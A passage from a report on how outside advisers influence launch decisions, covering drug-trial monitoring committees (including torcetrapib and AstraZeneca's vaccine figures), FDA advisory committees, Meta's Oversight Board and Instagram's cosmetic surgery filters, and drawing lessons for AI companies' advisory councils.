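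The main US text on data monitoring committees is the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft made up mostly of recommendations that will replace guidance from 2006 once the agency finalises it. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) is the international standard for running trials, and it also leaves the decision to set up a committee to the trial's sponsor. The sponsor is usually the company developing the drug.

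The sponsor and the committee agree on a written charter, ideally before the first patient joins the trial. It sets out the questions the committee will address, the recommendations it can make, when it will meet and what data it will see. It should also cover how to remove members or disband the committee, and how to tell the FDA why. Google and DeepMind did not have to tell a regulator why they closed their advisory bodies, and OpenAI gave no reason on its website when two names disappeared from its well-being council.

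The sponsor usually helps choose the members, much as OpenAI chose its council. But apart from their fees, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the company or its direct competitors. The FDA also considers people with strong views about the treatment unsuitable. By that standard, neither a psychologist who had campaigned against companion chatbots nor an enthusiast for them could sit on a committee monitoring one.

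During the trial, an independent statistician compares the treatment groups and shows the comparison to the committee but not to the company sponsoring the trial. A company that knew the interim results might run the rest of the trial differently, perhaps without meaning to. Labelling the groups A and B would not remove this risk, because a company that saw more deaths in one group might guess which group was taking its drug.

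A data monitoring committee knows more than the company about how the patients are doing, which reverses the usual relationship between a company and its advisers. OpenAI's well-being council, for example, knew about adult mode only what OpenAI chose to tell it. Executives can't easily dismiss a data monitoring committee's advice by saying that outsiders don't understand the product. However, *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility* (Fleming, Sharples and colleagues, 2008) found that trials do not always keep interim results confidential.

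#### Limits agreed in advance

The committee has to tell real harm from bad luck, and checking the data repeatedly makes this harder. If a statistical test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each time, running it at five evenly spaced points in the trial raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%. The sponsor and the committee therefore agree beforehand on how strong the evidence must be to stop early. They usually demand less evidence to stop for harm than to stop because the drug is working. A committee can also recommend stopping a trial that has almost no chance of showing a benefit.

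Setting the limits early also commits executives to the criteria before they know the results. After spending years on a drug, they might otherwise find reasons to discount some deaths.

The limits do not make the decision automatic, because the committee can ask for further analyses and has to weigh harms against benefits. A cancer drug that caused a few heart attacks might still be worth testing if it was keeping many more patients alive. Relying strictly on a limit could also delay a warning, for example if deaths stayed just below it while heart failure, strokes and blood pressure were all getting worse.

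#### From recommendation to decision

Meetings usually begin with an open session, in which the company's representatives can discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the results stay for the closed session, where they compare the groups and agree on a recommendation.

The advisers most often recommend continuing the trial, and their report can be a single sentence. They may also suggest lowering the dose, excluding patients who seem especially vulnerable, telling participants about a new risk, pausing enrolment or stopping the trial. If they want a change, they explain why and give the sponsor only the data it needs to decide. If the sponsor rejects the advice, the trial can then continue without the sponsor knowing the full interim results.

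The sponsor makes the final decision, so the committee has no more binding power than OpenAI's council. But sponsors and investigators must tell the ethics boards overseeing the trial about significant new information, which can include the committee's recommendations. If the committee reports a worrying pattern of harm, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to notify the FDA. A sponsor that ends a trial over safety must promptly tell the agency.

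The FDA also asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, even when the harms are not serious enough for the law to require a report. After the trial, it may request the committee's records and the data behind each interim analysis. If a company overrode a warning, the FDA could therefore read that warning when deciding whether to approve the drug.

### How a committee stopped torcetrapib

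Pfizer developed torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, or "good", cholesterol. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, publicly suggested that the drug might prove one of the biggest advances against heart disease in decades, according to Berenson's *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (2006). Pfizer hoped to win FDA approval in 2007.

Pfizer was testing torcetrapib on 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. They all took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug that the company sold as Lipitor, and half of them also took torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that after a year HDL, the "good" cholesterol, had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%.

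The data monitoring committee reviewed the trial every month. Around the start of November, it told Pfizer there was no reason to stop it, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). By its next report, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The groups had 7,533 and 7,534 patients, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010).

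A rough calculation shows how unusual this difference was. If torcetrapib had no effect on survival, each of the 133 deaths was equally likely to occur in either group. Chance alone would then typically produce a difference of around the square root of 133, or 11.5 deaths. The actual difference was 2.7 times as large:

$$z = \frac{82-51}{\sqrt{82+51}} = \frac{31}{11.5} \approx 2.7$$

A gap at least this wide, in either direction, would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time. In Barter and colleagues' fuller analysis, the figure was 0.6%, and torcetrapib raised the risk of death by an estimated 58%. A committee with a 1% limit would have had grounds to stop the trial. This committee had been checking every month, which made a false alarm at some point in the trial more likely than a single test implies. But the deaths were not the only sign of harm, since heart attacks and other major cardiovascular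 events were also about 25% more likely with torcetrapib.

After a median of 550 days in the trial, about 1.1% of patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 0.7% of the others. That was roughly one extra death for every 240 patients taking the drug. Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the difference, especially since people with heart disease and diabetes often die of heart attacks. At one London centre, none of the 148 patients in the trial died.

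The committee gave its recommendation on Friday evening. Pfizer's chief scientist, John LaMattina, learned of it at seven the next morning, and by eight the company's senior leaders were discussing the results on a conference call. Less than three hours later, they decided to stop the trial. Pfizer told the FDA at 4 p.m., according to Patient Care Online's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster*, and shortly after nine that evening it announced that it was abandoning the drug.

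#### Should the committee have acted sooner?

Some patients died while the committee was watching the gap between the groups. Two doctors, Gorm Boje Jensen and John Hampton, argued in the *British Medical Journal* that the committee was right to continue the trial until it was reasonably confident that the drug was harmful. According to PharmaTimes' *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (2007), they thought it would be "simplistic" to say that the trial caused 31 unnecessary deaths, because even the final difference could have been due to chance.

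In a hypothetical earlier count with 30 deaths in the drug group and 20 in the other, the same calculation gives 1.4, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The drug would look 50% deadlier, but stopping the trial then might well mean discarding a treatment that could save many lives.

Jensen and Hampton also said that nothing about how torcetrapib worked had suggested serious side effects, which is more debatable. Earlier trials had shown that it raised blood pressure, a worrying effect in a heart drug, and a committee could reasonably require less proof of harm when there is already reason to expect it. Still, later analysis did not clearly link the deaths to blood pressure. The extra deaths seemed to be among patients whose blood pressure had risen less.

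#### How much did the advice matter?

Pfizer abandoned the drug, so the case rates 4 for size of change (launch stopped). The evidence of the committee's influence is strong because Pfizer accepted its recommendation, and Pfizer's staff had not seen the results before the committee reported them. Kindler's optimism that Thursday makes it hard to believe the company was already planning to drop the drug.

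Pfizer's executives would probably have responded the same way, though, if someone other than the committee had shown them those numbers. Merck was facing lawsuits over Vioxx, a painkiller it had withdrawn after evidence emerged that it could cause heart attacks and strokes, and Pfizer would have risked something worse by continuing to develop a drug that appeared to kill people.

The committee's influence came mainly from finding the deaths early. Pfizer had hoped for approval in 2007, two years before the trial was due to end. If the FDA had approved the drug then, doctors would have given it first to the patients at highest risk, whose heart attacks would not have seemed unusual. Medical Xpress suggests that hundreds or even thousands might have died.

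### AstraZeneca's outdated vaccine figures

A monitoring committee can also object to what a company tells the public. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced in *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) that its vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness. Late that day, the committee overseeing the trial told the company and two US government agencies that it was concerned about the announcement. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), made the concern public. According to Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, the committee thought AstraZeneca might have used outdated information that gave "an incomplete view of the efficacy data".

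AstraZeneca replied that the figures came from a pre-planned interim analysis with a cut-off date of 17 February. It had also reviewed a preliminary version of the fuller analysis and found it consistent with the interim results, according to HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021). But the committee had written to the company that the vaccine's efficacy was probably between 69% and 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), which drew on New York Times reporting.

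CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reported that AstraZeneca agreed to work with the committee. The company released the fuller results three days after its first announcement, with a new efficacy figure of 76%.

| | Announced on 22 March | Announced three days later |
|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic cases | 141 | 190 |
| Efficacy | 79% | 76% |
| Implied cases among vaccinated people | About 42 | About 62 |
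| Implied cases in the placebo group | About 99 | About 128 |

The last two rows follow from the trial's design, in which twice as many people received the vaccine as the placebo. If efficacy is 79%, a vaccinated person has 21% of the risk of someone who received the placebo. The vaccine group, being twice as large, should therefore have about 42 cases for every 100 in the placebo group.

Comparing the two columns suggests why the committee was worried. About 20 of the 49 additional cases were among vaccinated people and 29 were in the placebo group. On their own, these later cases imply an efficacy of

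$$1 - \frac{20}{2 \times 29} \approx 66\%$$

The estimate is rough because it rests on few cases and assumes that nobody reclassified the earlier ones. But it suggests that leaving out the newer data made the vaccine look slightly better.

AstraZeneca had a reasonable defence. It had planned the interim analysis in advance, and the final figure was only three percentage points lower. A public rebuke could also have made people needlessly suspicious of a useful vaccine. Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID, still thought the vaccine was probably very good. But a company that knows about newer, less flattering data should at least mention them, and the committee could hardly have corrected the public impression without speaking to someone outside the company.

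The episode rates 2 (details changed) because the committee affected how AstraZeneca presented its results, not whether it released the vaccine. The evidence is fairly strong because AstraZeneca publicly agreed to the request. But the company was already checking the fuller analysis and would have needed it to apply for authorisation, so the committee probably affected the timing of the second announcement more than its content.

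The disagreement became public within about a day because the committee could take its concern to government agencies, one of which published it. OpenAI's well-being council had no equivalent outlet when it objected to adult mode. AstraZeneca also needed the FDA's authorisation to offer the vaccine in the United States, and official doubts about its figures could have jeopardised that.

### Advice on who gets an experimental drug

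Some drug companies have also sought outside advice on ethics. In 2015 Johnson & Johnson asked Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, to set up a committee of doctors, ethicists and patient representatives. The committee advised the company on requests from seriously ill people who wanted an unapproved drug but could not join a clinical trial, and the company made the final decisions. The committee began with daratumumab, a cancer drug that was in short supply.

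This committee had a narrower task than committees that monitor trials. The company had already decided to give the drug to some patients outside its trials, and the committee helped choose them fairly. That choice can matter a great deal to a patient, but this case does not show whether a company would give up a product if advised to on ethical grounds.

An outside committee also helps a company that has to refuse desperate patients, because a refusal based on independent advice is easier to defend than one from the company's own staff, which may look like a business decision. Johnson & Johnson therefore had a reason to accept the committee's recommendations even when it had no strong opinion about a case. The committee would rate above 1 only if it had changed the company's mind about particular patients. A high rate of agreement would not show that it had, because the company's doctors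 might have chosen the same patients.

### How often does the FDA follow its advisory committees?

The FDA's advisory committees vote in public on specific questions, and the agency then makes a public decision, so researchers can count how often its decisions match the votes. Because the FDA is a regulator, these counts provide little direct evidence of how companies treat advice.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which FDA advisory committees voted, covering several kinds of medical product. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and in about three-quarters of those disagreements the agency was more restrictive than its advisers.

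Daval and colleagues (2023) looked only at drugs, across 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. When a committee voted in favour of approval, the FDA approved the drug 97% of the time. After a negative vote, it still approved the drug 33% of the time.

The FDA looks stricter than its advisers in the first study and more lenient in the second. This may be partly because the first study included medical devices and decisions other than approval. The length of follow-up can also matter, because the FDA sometimes rejects a drug and then approves it years later, after the company has supplied more evidence.

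In the second study, the FDA approved 97% of drugs after a positive vote and 33% after a negative one. This difference of 64 percentage points does not measure influence as Dahl defines it, because the drugs in the two groups were not alike. A drug with excellent trial results will tend to impress both the committee and the FDA's own scientists, so the committee and the agency would often agree even if the agency ignored every vote.

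The FDA approves a third of the drugs its advisers oppose, so a negative vote is not a veto. Even after a negative vote, patients' groups may want the drug despite weak evidence, and the company will usually keep pressing for approval. After a positive vote, the FDA has less reason to refuse unless its own staff have found a serious problem.

#### Aducanumab

The FDA's approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, is the best-known recent case of the agency overruling its advisers. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail, but later concluded that one of them showed a benefit at a high dose. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

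The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company then has to run another trial to confirm the benefit. For aducanumab, the measure was the amount of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the 2023 study of how often the FDA follows its committees.

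The case rates 1 (consulted only), or perhaps 2. The advisers may have made it harder for the FDA to grant ordinary approval and so pushed it towards a form that required another trial, but the only public evidence for this is the order of events. Their resignations did not reverse the approval. In 2024 Biogen announced it was giving up the drug, which had sold poorly. The committee's doubts may have contributed to the poor sales by making doctors and insurers wary. A count of FDA decisions would miss this kind of influence.

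The FDA does not have to consult a committee about every drug, so it can also avoid a negative vote by not seeking one. Meetings became less common over the period that Daval and colleagues studied, and in 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to move away from using committees to review individual drugs. If the FDA consults committees less often, a high rate of agreement will be weaker evidence of their influence, because the agency might be skipping the cases in which it expects them to object.

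### What would carry over to AI?

An AI company could copy much of this procedure by writing a charter, having an independent statistician analyse the results and agreeing on the limits before a launch. But the committee that stopped torcetrapib also had a clear outcome to count, a control group for comparison and a regulator waiting for the results.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to measure than deaths in a drug trial. Two psychologists could disagree about whether a man who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night is dependent on it or just enjoys it. A company and its advisers could agree on a questionnaire and a threshold beforehand, but they would have to choose carefully. The drug torcetrapib improved cholesterol while raising the risk of death, and a companion chatbot could likewise earn excellent ratings from users who were becoming more isolated.

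A control group matters because many of the harms attributed to chatbots also happen without them. Some lonely people become lonelier, and some people in distress harm themselves, whether or not they use ChatGPT. A few terrible cases can't show whether ChatGPT has made such harm more common, just as a few heart attacks would not have shown that torcetrapib was harmful. Companies could find out by offering a new feature to a random half of the adults who agree to take part in a study.

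Large AI companies have enough users to detect even rare harms this way. Suppose a feature doubles the risk of a harm that would otherwise affect 1 in 10,000 people during the study. With 220,000 people in each group, the company would expect about 44 cases among those with the feature and 22 among the rest. The calculation used for torcetrapib then gives

$$\frac{44-22}{\sqrt{44+22}} \approx 2.7$$

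A chatbot company would find it harder to learn what had happened to the participants. Investigators in a drug trial follow their patients and record deaths, but the company might see only that someone had stopped logging in. It would need participants' permission to contact them or check their medical records, and the people at greatest risk might be the least likely to agree.

The pace of AI releases is another obstacle. The FDA warns that a committee may be of little use in a short trial, because everyone may have been treated before it can meet. An AI company's advisers are in a similar position if the company gives a feature to all its users on the same day. A gradual release would give them time to compare groups, though it would slow the launch.

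The regulator is the hardest part for a company to reproduce. Pfizer could not sell torcetrapib without the FDA's approval, so it had little to gain from hiding or disputing the deaths. OpenAI did not have to prove to a comparable agency that adult mode was safe. Even with a perfect charter and a committee that had seen all the data, OpenAI could have launched the day after being advised to stop.

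## What have social media companies done with outside advice?

Social media companies, like AI companies, can release most new features without a regulator's approval, so their outside advisers need another source of influence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given unusually strong formal powers to its Oversight Board, a group of outsiders. The board can overrule the company on individual posts, and Meta has adopted many of its policy recommendations at least in part. But the board has no right to review a product before launch. Meta consulted other experts about Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, allowed the filters despite their concerns. More than six years later, Meta agreed to ban the filters for under-18s to settle a lawsuit.

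### How the Oversight Board works

In July 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) described itself as an independent body of 20 experts from around the world. Facebook (now Meta) chose the first co-chairs in 2020 and then picked the other early members with them. Meta bars its employees, their spouses and its former employees from serving, and it cannot fire members. OpenAI has announced no such protection for its well-being council.

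Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back when it dislikes a ruling, but it decides whether to add more. It had paid more than $280 million by spring 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. DeepMind Health's reviewers, by comparison, had a budget of £50,000.

The board's binding power covers individual posts. Users can appeal to it, and Meta can refer difficult cases. In September 2026, for example, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video of a local UK politician on Facebook, because the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026)). In a little over five years, the board published more than 200 such decisions out of millions of requests, and some took months.

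A ruling can also leave the remedy to Meta. After Meta suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, the Oversight Board agreed that Trump had broken the rules but found that the rules did not allow an "indefinite" suspension. Meta then replaced it with a two-year suspension.

A law review article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, argues that even these rulings "technically bind no one", because Meta created the board voluntarily and no state has given it authority. That is legally correct, but in practice Meta would have to break a very public promise to leave up a post the board had told it to remove, and Meta gives up little by complying when the dispute is about one video.

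The Oversight Board's recommendations about Meta's general rules can be much harder to carry out than its decisions on individual posts, and they are only advisory. Meta must respond within 60 days but can reject them.

### Does the board have a say over launches?

Meta can ask the Oversight Board for advice on a launch but does not have to. The clearest example so far of such a request concerns Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to other people's posts. In the second half of 2025, the board agreed to advise on expanding the feature worldwide. Meta wanted to know which factors to consider and how to weigh them, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

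By then, Meta had already introduced Community Notes in the United States, so it asked only where and how to expand the feature. The answer could still matter a great deal in a country where a government or an organised group might manipulate the notes. Turner expected the board's opinion to guide the expansion but reported no change that it had caused, so the case rates 1 for size of change (consulted only), documented by the decision-maker. It would rate 3 if Meta kept the feature out of a country because of the board's advice.

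The board had less of a role when Meta announced plans in 2026 to use more advanced AI models to moderate posts and help users. Its four co-chairs responded the following week in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the possible benefits, such as better moderation in languages that Meta had served poorly, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language. They also urged Meta to publish its test results and offered to assess the new systems. Meta may have briefed them privately beforehand, but they don't mention it. If the board had been guaranteed a role before launch, it would not have needed to offer its help after the announcement.

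The board has also tried to influence launches through its recommendations. One, from November 2025, was about moderating new types of content, and Meta classed it as work the company already did. Even if Meta had fully accepted that recommendation, its own staff would have run the process.

Most of the work of Meta's Oversight Board concerns mistakes the company has made. In October 2026 the board criticised Meta for removing accounts linked to the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States and restricting accounts associated with Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during election periods. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the board asked why these accounts were not in Cross-Check, a programme that gives prominent accounts an extra human review before Meta acts against them. The advice may prevent a similar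 mistake at the next election, but it came after Meta had removed or restricted these accounts.

### How many recommendations does Meta follow?

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the board by the end of 2025, according to Turner. In May 2026, board co-chair Mansour wrote in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta had implemented 75% of the board's recommendations "in full or in part". If that share applied to the 326, Meta would have implemented about 245 of them at least partly.

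Others often leave out the words "or in part" when they repeat the figure. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Engadget reports that Meta "agreed to at least some changes" in response to 75% of them, which is a weaker claim because a company can agree to a change and never make it.

One recent decision shows how much the result depends on how Meta's responses are counted. In March 2026 the board ruled on a fabricated video that seemed to show an attack on Israel, and made seven recommendations about deceptive AI content. Meta answered on 8 May. According to Mansour, it declined one recommendation, described another as work it already did, and said it had partly implemented three and was still assessing whether the other two were feasible.

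| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| Meta carried out the recommendation in full | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Meta carried it out in full or in part | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Meta carried it out in full or in part, or says it already does the work | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| As in the row above, but counting only recommendations Meta has finished assessing | 4 of 5 (80%) |

These are early answers to a single decision, and the share may rise as Meta finishes the work. But on their own, the 80% and the 0% give completely different impressions of how Meta responded. Mansour does not explain whether the overall 75% includes work Meta says it had already done, or whether the denominator includes unanswered recommendations.

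A high figure helps the board show that it deserves its funding and helps Meta show that it listens. The board's public tracker, which separates demonstrated changes from reported ones, is a useful check.

Even a carefully checked percentage would give equal weight to a small edit to a help page and an entirely new set of rules. If Meta accepts the easy requests and declines the hard ones, it could carry out three-quarters of the recommendations while changing little that it cares about.

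Meta can also meet its 60-day deadline without reaching a decision, by replying that it is assessing feasibility. Mansour writes that many earlier recommendations have stayed under assessment for a long time, a few of them for more than two years. Some technical changes do take that long to plan. But a response deadline doesn't help advisers much if the company can postpone its decision indefinitely, and a company planning a launch could release the product long before it finished considering the advice.

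### Rules that changed, and one that didn't

The board's advice on manipulated media helped change a rule across Meta's platforms. The old policy covered only videos made or altered with AI so that a person appeared to say something they had not said. The board criticised the policy as too narrow in early 2024, and Meta agreed. Engadget reports that the criticism led Meta to adopt new rules on labelling AI content.

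This rates 2 (details changed), documented by the decision-maker. Meta might have broadened its labels anyway, because AI image generators were spreading quickly before several major elections and the company was already working with others on ways to identify AI images. The board probably contributed most clearly by explaining what was wrong with the existing rule.

Turner writes that Meta also followed the board's guidance by giving users more specific notices when it removes their posts after a government reports that the posts break local law. Over a year, the rate at which Meta notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. This change also rates 2, but it is better documented than OpenAI's change to the tone of its alerts to parents because Meta published some numbers. Those numbers measure how often users got a notice, not whether the notice was useful.

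Meta declined the most ambitious of the board's seven recommendations from March 2026, to create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. Mansour called this "a missed opportunity for structural clarity". Meta could reasonably think that a fake video does the same harm however it was made, and that two sets of rules would confuse people. The board would reply that users currently have to look in several places to find out what they may post. The case rates 1 because the board got a public answer but not the separate rules.

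### How Meta went around the board

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, relax its rules on hate speech and stop proactively looking for many kinds of violation. These were among the biggest changes to its content rules since the Oversight Board began work. Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on major policies, but it did not consult the board on these changes, according to Engadget. Zuckerberg reportedly pushed for them himself after meeting Trump, then president-elect.

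The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. It also objected that Meta had not said publicly whether it had checked how the changes might affect human rights. The original decision rates 0 because the board had no chance to influence it.

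Meta must respond to its Oversight Board's recommendations, but it doesn't have to ask for one before it acts. Axon went further and committed to consult its advisers, but it still announced its Taser drones for schools without doing so.

The board could examine the rules once they were public, and Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reports that it soon began work on them. By then, reversing the policy would have embarrassed Meta, so the board was in a much worse position to ask for major changes than it would have been in December.

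#### Who pays, and who else may hire the board?

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and signalled more cuts, and the board's staff expected layoffs. Sources also told Platformer that Meta was sending the board fewer cases and policy questions.

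The following month, a co-chair announced that Meta had committed more money to keep the board running through 2028 and would continue to refer cases to it and answer its recommendations (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*). MediaPost, citing Reuters, put the amount at $13 million, less than 5% of what Meta had paid before, though it supplemented money already in the trust. The announcement did not settle what would happen after 2028.

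The trust makes it difficult for Meta to punish the board for any single ruling, but Meta could still gradually lose interest in the board. A member who wants the board to survive until 2029 may therefore hesitate to challenge Meta over one of Zuckerberg's favourite projects, even though Meta cannot fire anyone.

Working with other companies could make the board less dependent on Meta. According to Engadget, some AI companies had privately said they were open to this, and in autumn 2025 the board began asking Meta for permission. Meta would have to approve changes to the board's governing legal documents, and by mid-April 2026 it had not indicated whether it would.

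Meta has a legitimate reason to hesitate, because its staff have briefed board members on confidential details of its moderation systems, and it now competes with the AI companies that might hire those members. Still, Meta once encouraged the idea that its board might serve the whole industry. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI avoided this problem by taking no payment and offering their advice to any AI company from the start. This was easier for them because they had no large staff to pay.

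### Safety councils with fewer protections

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, set up in 2016, had no trust fund, and its advice was not binding. It grew to about 100 outside organisations and experts, which advised on problems such as child exploitation, harassment and self-harm. Three members resigned publicly in early December 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, because they believed users were becoming less safe. Days later, Twitter emailed the remaining members to say it was disbanding the council, which had been due to meet company representatives that evening.

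Twitter made no visible concession after the three resignations. At Axon, nine people resigned together over a single unpopular product, and the company paused it. Musk had already dismissed much of Twitter's staff and was openly remaking the company, so losing the approval of advisers chosen by his predecessors probably did him little harm.

Meta, Snap and TikTok also consult standing groups of safety specialists. These groups may well prevent bad decisions in private, but outsiders can't trace their advice from request to response the way they can with the Oversight Board's recommendations. A company's statement that specialists "informed" a new safety feature supports a rating of 1, as it did for ChatGPT's trusted contact feature.

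Instagram credited outside specialists more specifically in February 2019, when it banned graphic images of self-harm. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the company had reviewed its approach with experts on young people and suicide prevention. The ban covered images that Instagram had previously allowed, so it rates 2, documented by the decision-maker.

Instagram was also under public and political pressure. A few weeks earlier, the father of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had died by suicide, had publicly blamed Instagram, and ministers were threatening the company with new laws. Instagram would probably have acted anyway. The experts may have helped it decide what to ban and what to leave up, since people recovering from self-harm sometimes find it helpful to talk about their experience. It is unclear how much of this advice came from a standing council and how much from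 experts Instagram consulted just for this decision.

### Instagram's cosmetic surgery filters

Some Instagram filters imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery on a user's face in photos and videos. Meta temporarily banned these filters in 2019 and then had to decide whether to make the ban permanent. Lawsuits have since revealed more of the company's internal discussion of this deployment decision than the public usually sees.

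#### What the experts advised

Meta consulted a panel of 18 outside experts, who advised that the filters could harm teenage girls, according to lawyers for a young woman suing the company (Fortune, 2026). The experts came together only for this question, but Meta could reject their advice, as it could a standing council's. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the woman's lawyer, Mark Lanier, said that all 18 had raised concerns (Associated Press, *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial*, 2026).

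State attorneys general, who sued Meta separately, give a slightly different number. They quote an internal briefing that mentions 21 independent experts around the world, who generally agreed that the filters were concerning. The experts worried most about girls, young people in general and anyone with a history of mental health problems. They thought the filters could affect both the people who used them and those who only saw the altered pictures.

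These descriptions reached the public through Meta's opponents, who chose which documents to quote. An expert who "raised concerns" might have wanted a ban, an age limit or just more research. But the states also quote Instagram's head of policy at the time, who told colleagues that the outside experts were nearly unanimous about the harm and cited their views to support a ban.

Lawyers at the Los Angeles trial asked Zuckerberg about a study Meta had commissioned from the University of Chicago, which suggested that beauty filters harmed teenage girls' mental health, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*.

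#### What Zuckerberg decided

The states allege that Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice-president for product design, proposed the permanent ban on the filters in November 2019, and that executives unanimously supported it until Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, passed on Zuckerberg's doubts. Instagram's head of policy and its vice-president of product still argued for the ban. Memos for senior leaders described the consultation with experts. In early April 2020 Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting about the filters and then vetoed the ban, according to the complaint described by Fortune (2023).

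The states say Zuckerberg wrote in an email on 1 April that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data suggesting they were harmful. Stewart replied that she would support the decision but did not think it was the right one, given the risks.

The experts had no direct access to Zuckerberg, who made this decision. He received their views in documents that employees had written, and no meeting took place where anyone could question him about his reasons. By comparison, a drug trial's monitoring committee sends its own recommendation to the sponsor and can explain it in person. Better access might not have been enough, though, because the executives who agreed with the experts could not secure the ban either.

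At another trial, in Tennessee in August 2026, jurors saw emails in which several executives opposed the filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg (Hughes, 2026, *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears*). A former executive who had overseen responsible innovation testified that Zuckerberg had dismissed her concerns about the harm to teenagers. She also said that Meta's employees generally had good intentions about safety (Law360, *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*).

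#### Meta's account

Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that Meta had paused filters imitating cosmetic surgery after outside feedback about possible harm to young girls, then let users make them but did not recommend them. He called this "quite a reasonable" balance between well-being and free expression, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). He added that Meta never made such filters itself, and that telling users they couldn't make them would have been "going too far."

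Zuckerberg also said he has a "high bar" for blocking tools that people use to express themselves, and that the evidence against the filters did not meet it. In a recorded deposition shown to a New Mexico jury, he said that the "anecdotal examples" people had given him were not clear evidence of harm (Fortune (2026)). Meta pointed out in 2023 that it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

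The states allege that Meta kept the filters because removing them would have reduced the time young people spent on Instagram. Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. That makes short-term profit a less convincing motive, but a company can also want teenagers because they will become adult users.

#### How strong did the evidence need to be?

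The experts and Zuckerberg disagreed partly about who had to prove their case. The experts thought a plausible risk of serious harm to vulnerable teenagers was enough to keep the filters off Instagram, while Zuckerberg wanted clear evidence of harm before removing them. His standard protects harmless features from bans based on a hunch, and many adults no doubt used the filters as a joke. But it also meant teenagers would use the filters while researchers gathered evidence.

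Meta could have looked for better evidence itself by comparing users who had the filters with users who didn't. But such an experiment on teenagers would have been hard to justify if nearly every expert already feared that the filters would hurt them.

Banning the filters only for under-18s would have answered much of the free-expression argument, because adults could have kept using them. The ban would have been hard to enforce, since Instagram relied heavily on users to give their real age. At the Los Angeles trial, Lanier showed Zuckerberg internal estimates that more than 4 million children under 13 were on the platform despite its rules. But the ban would still have kept the filters from teenagers who had given their real age.

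#### The ban that came in 2026

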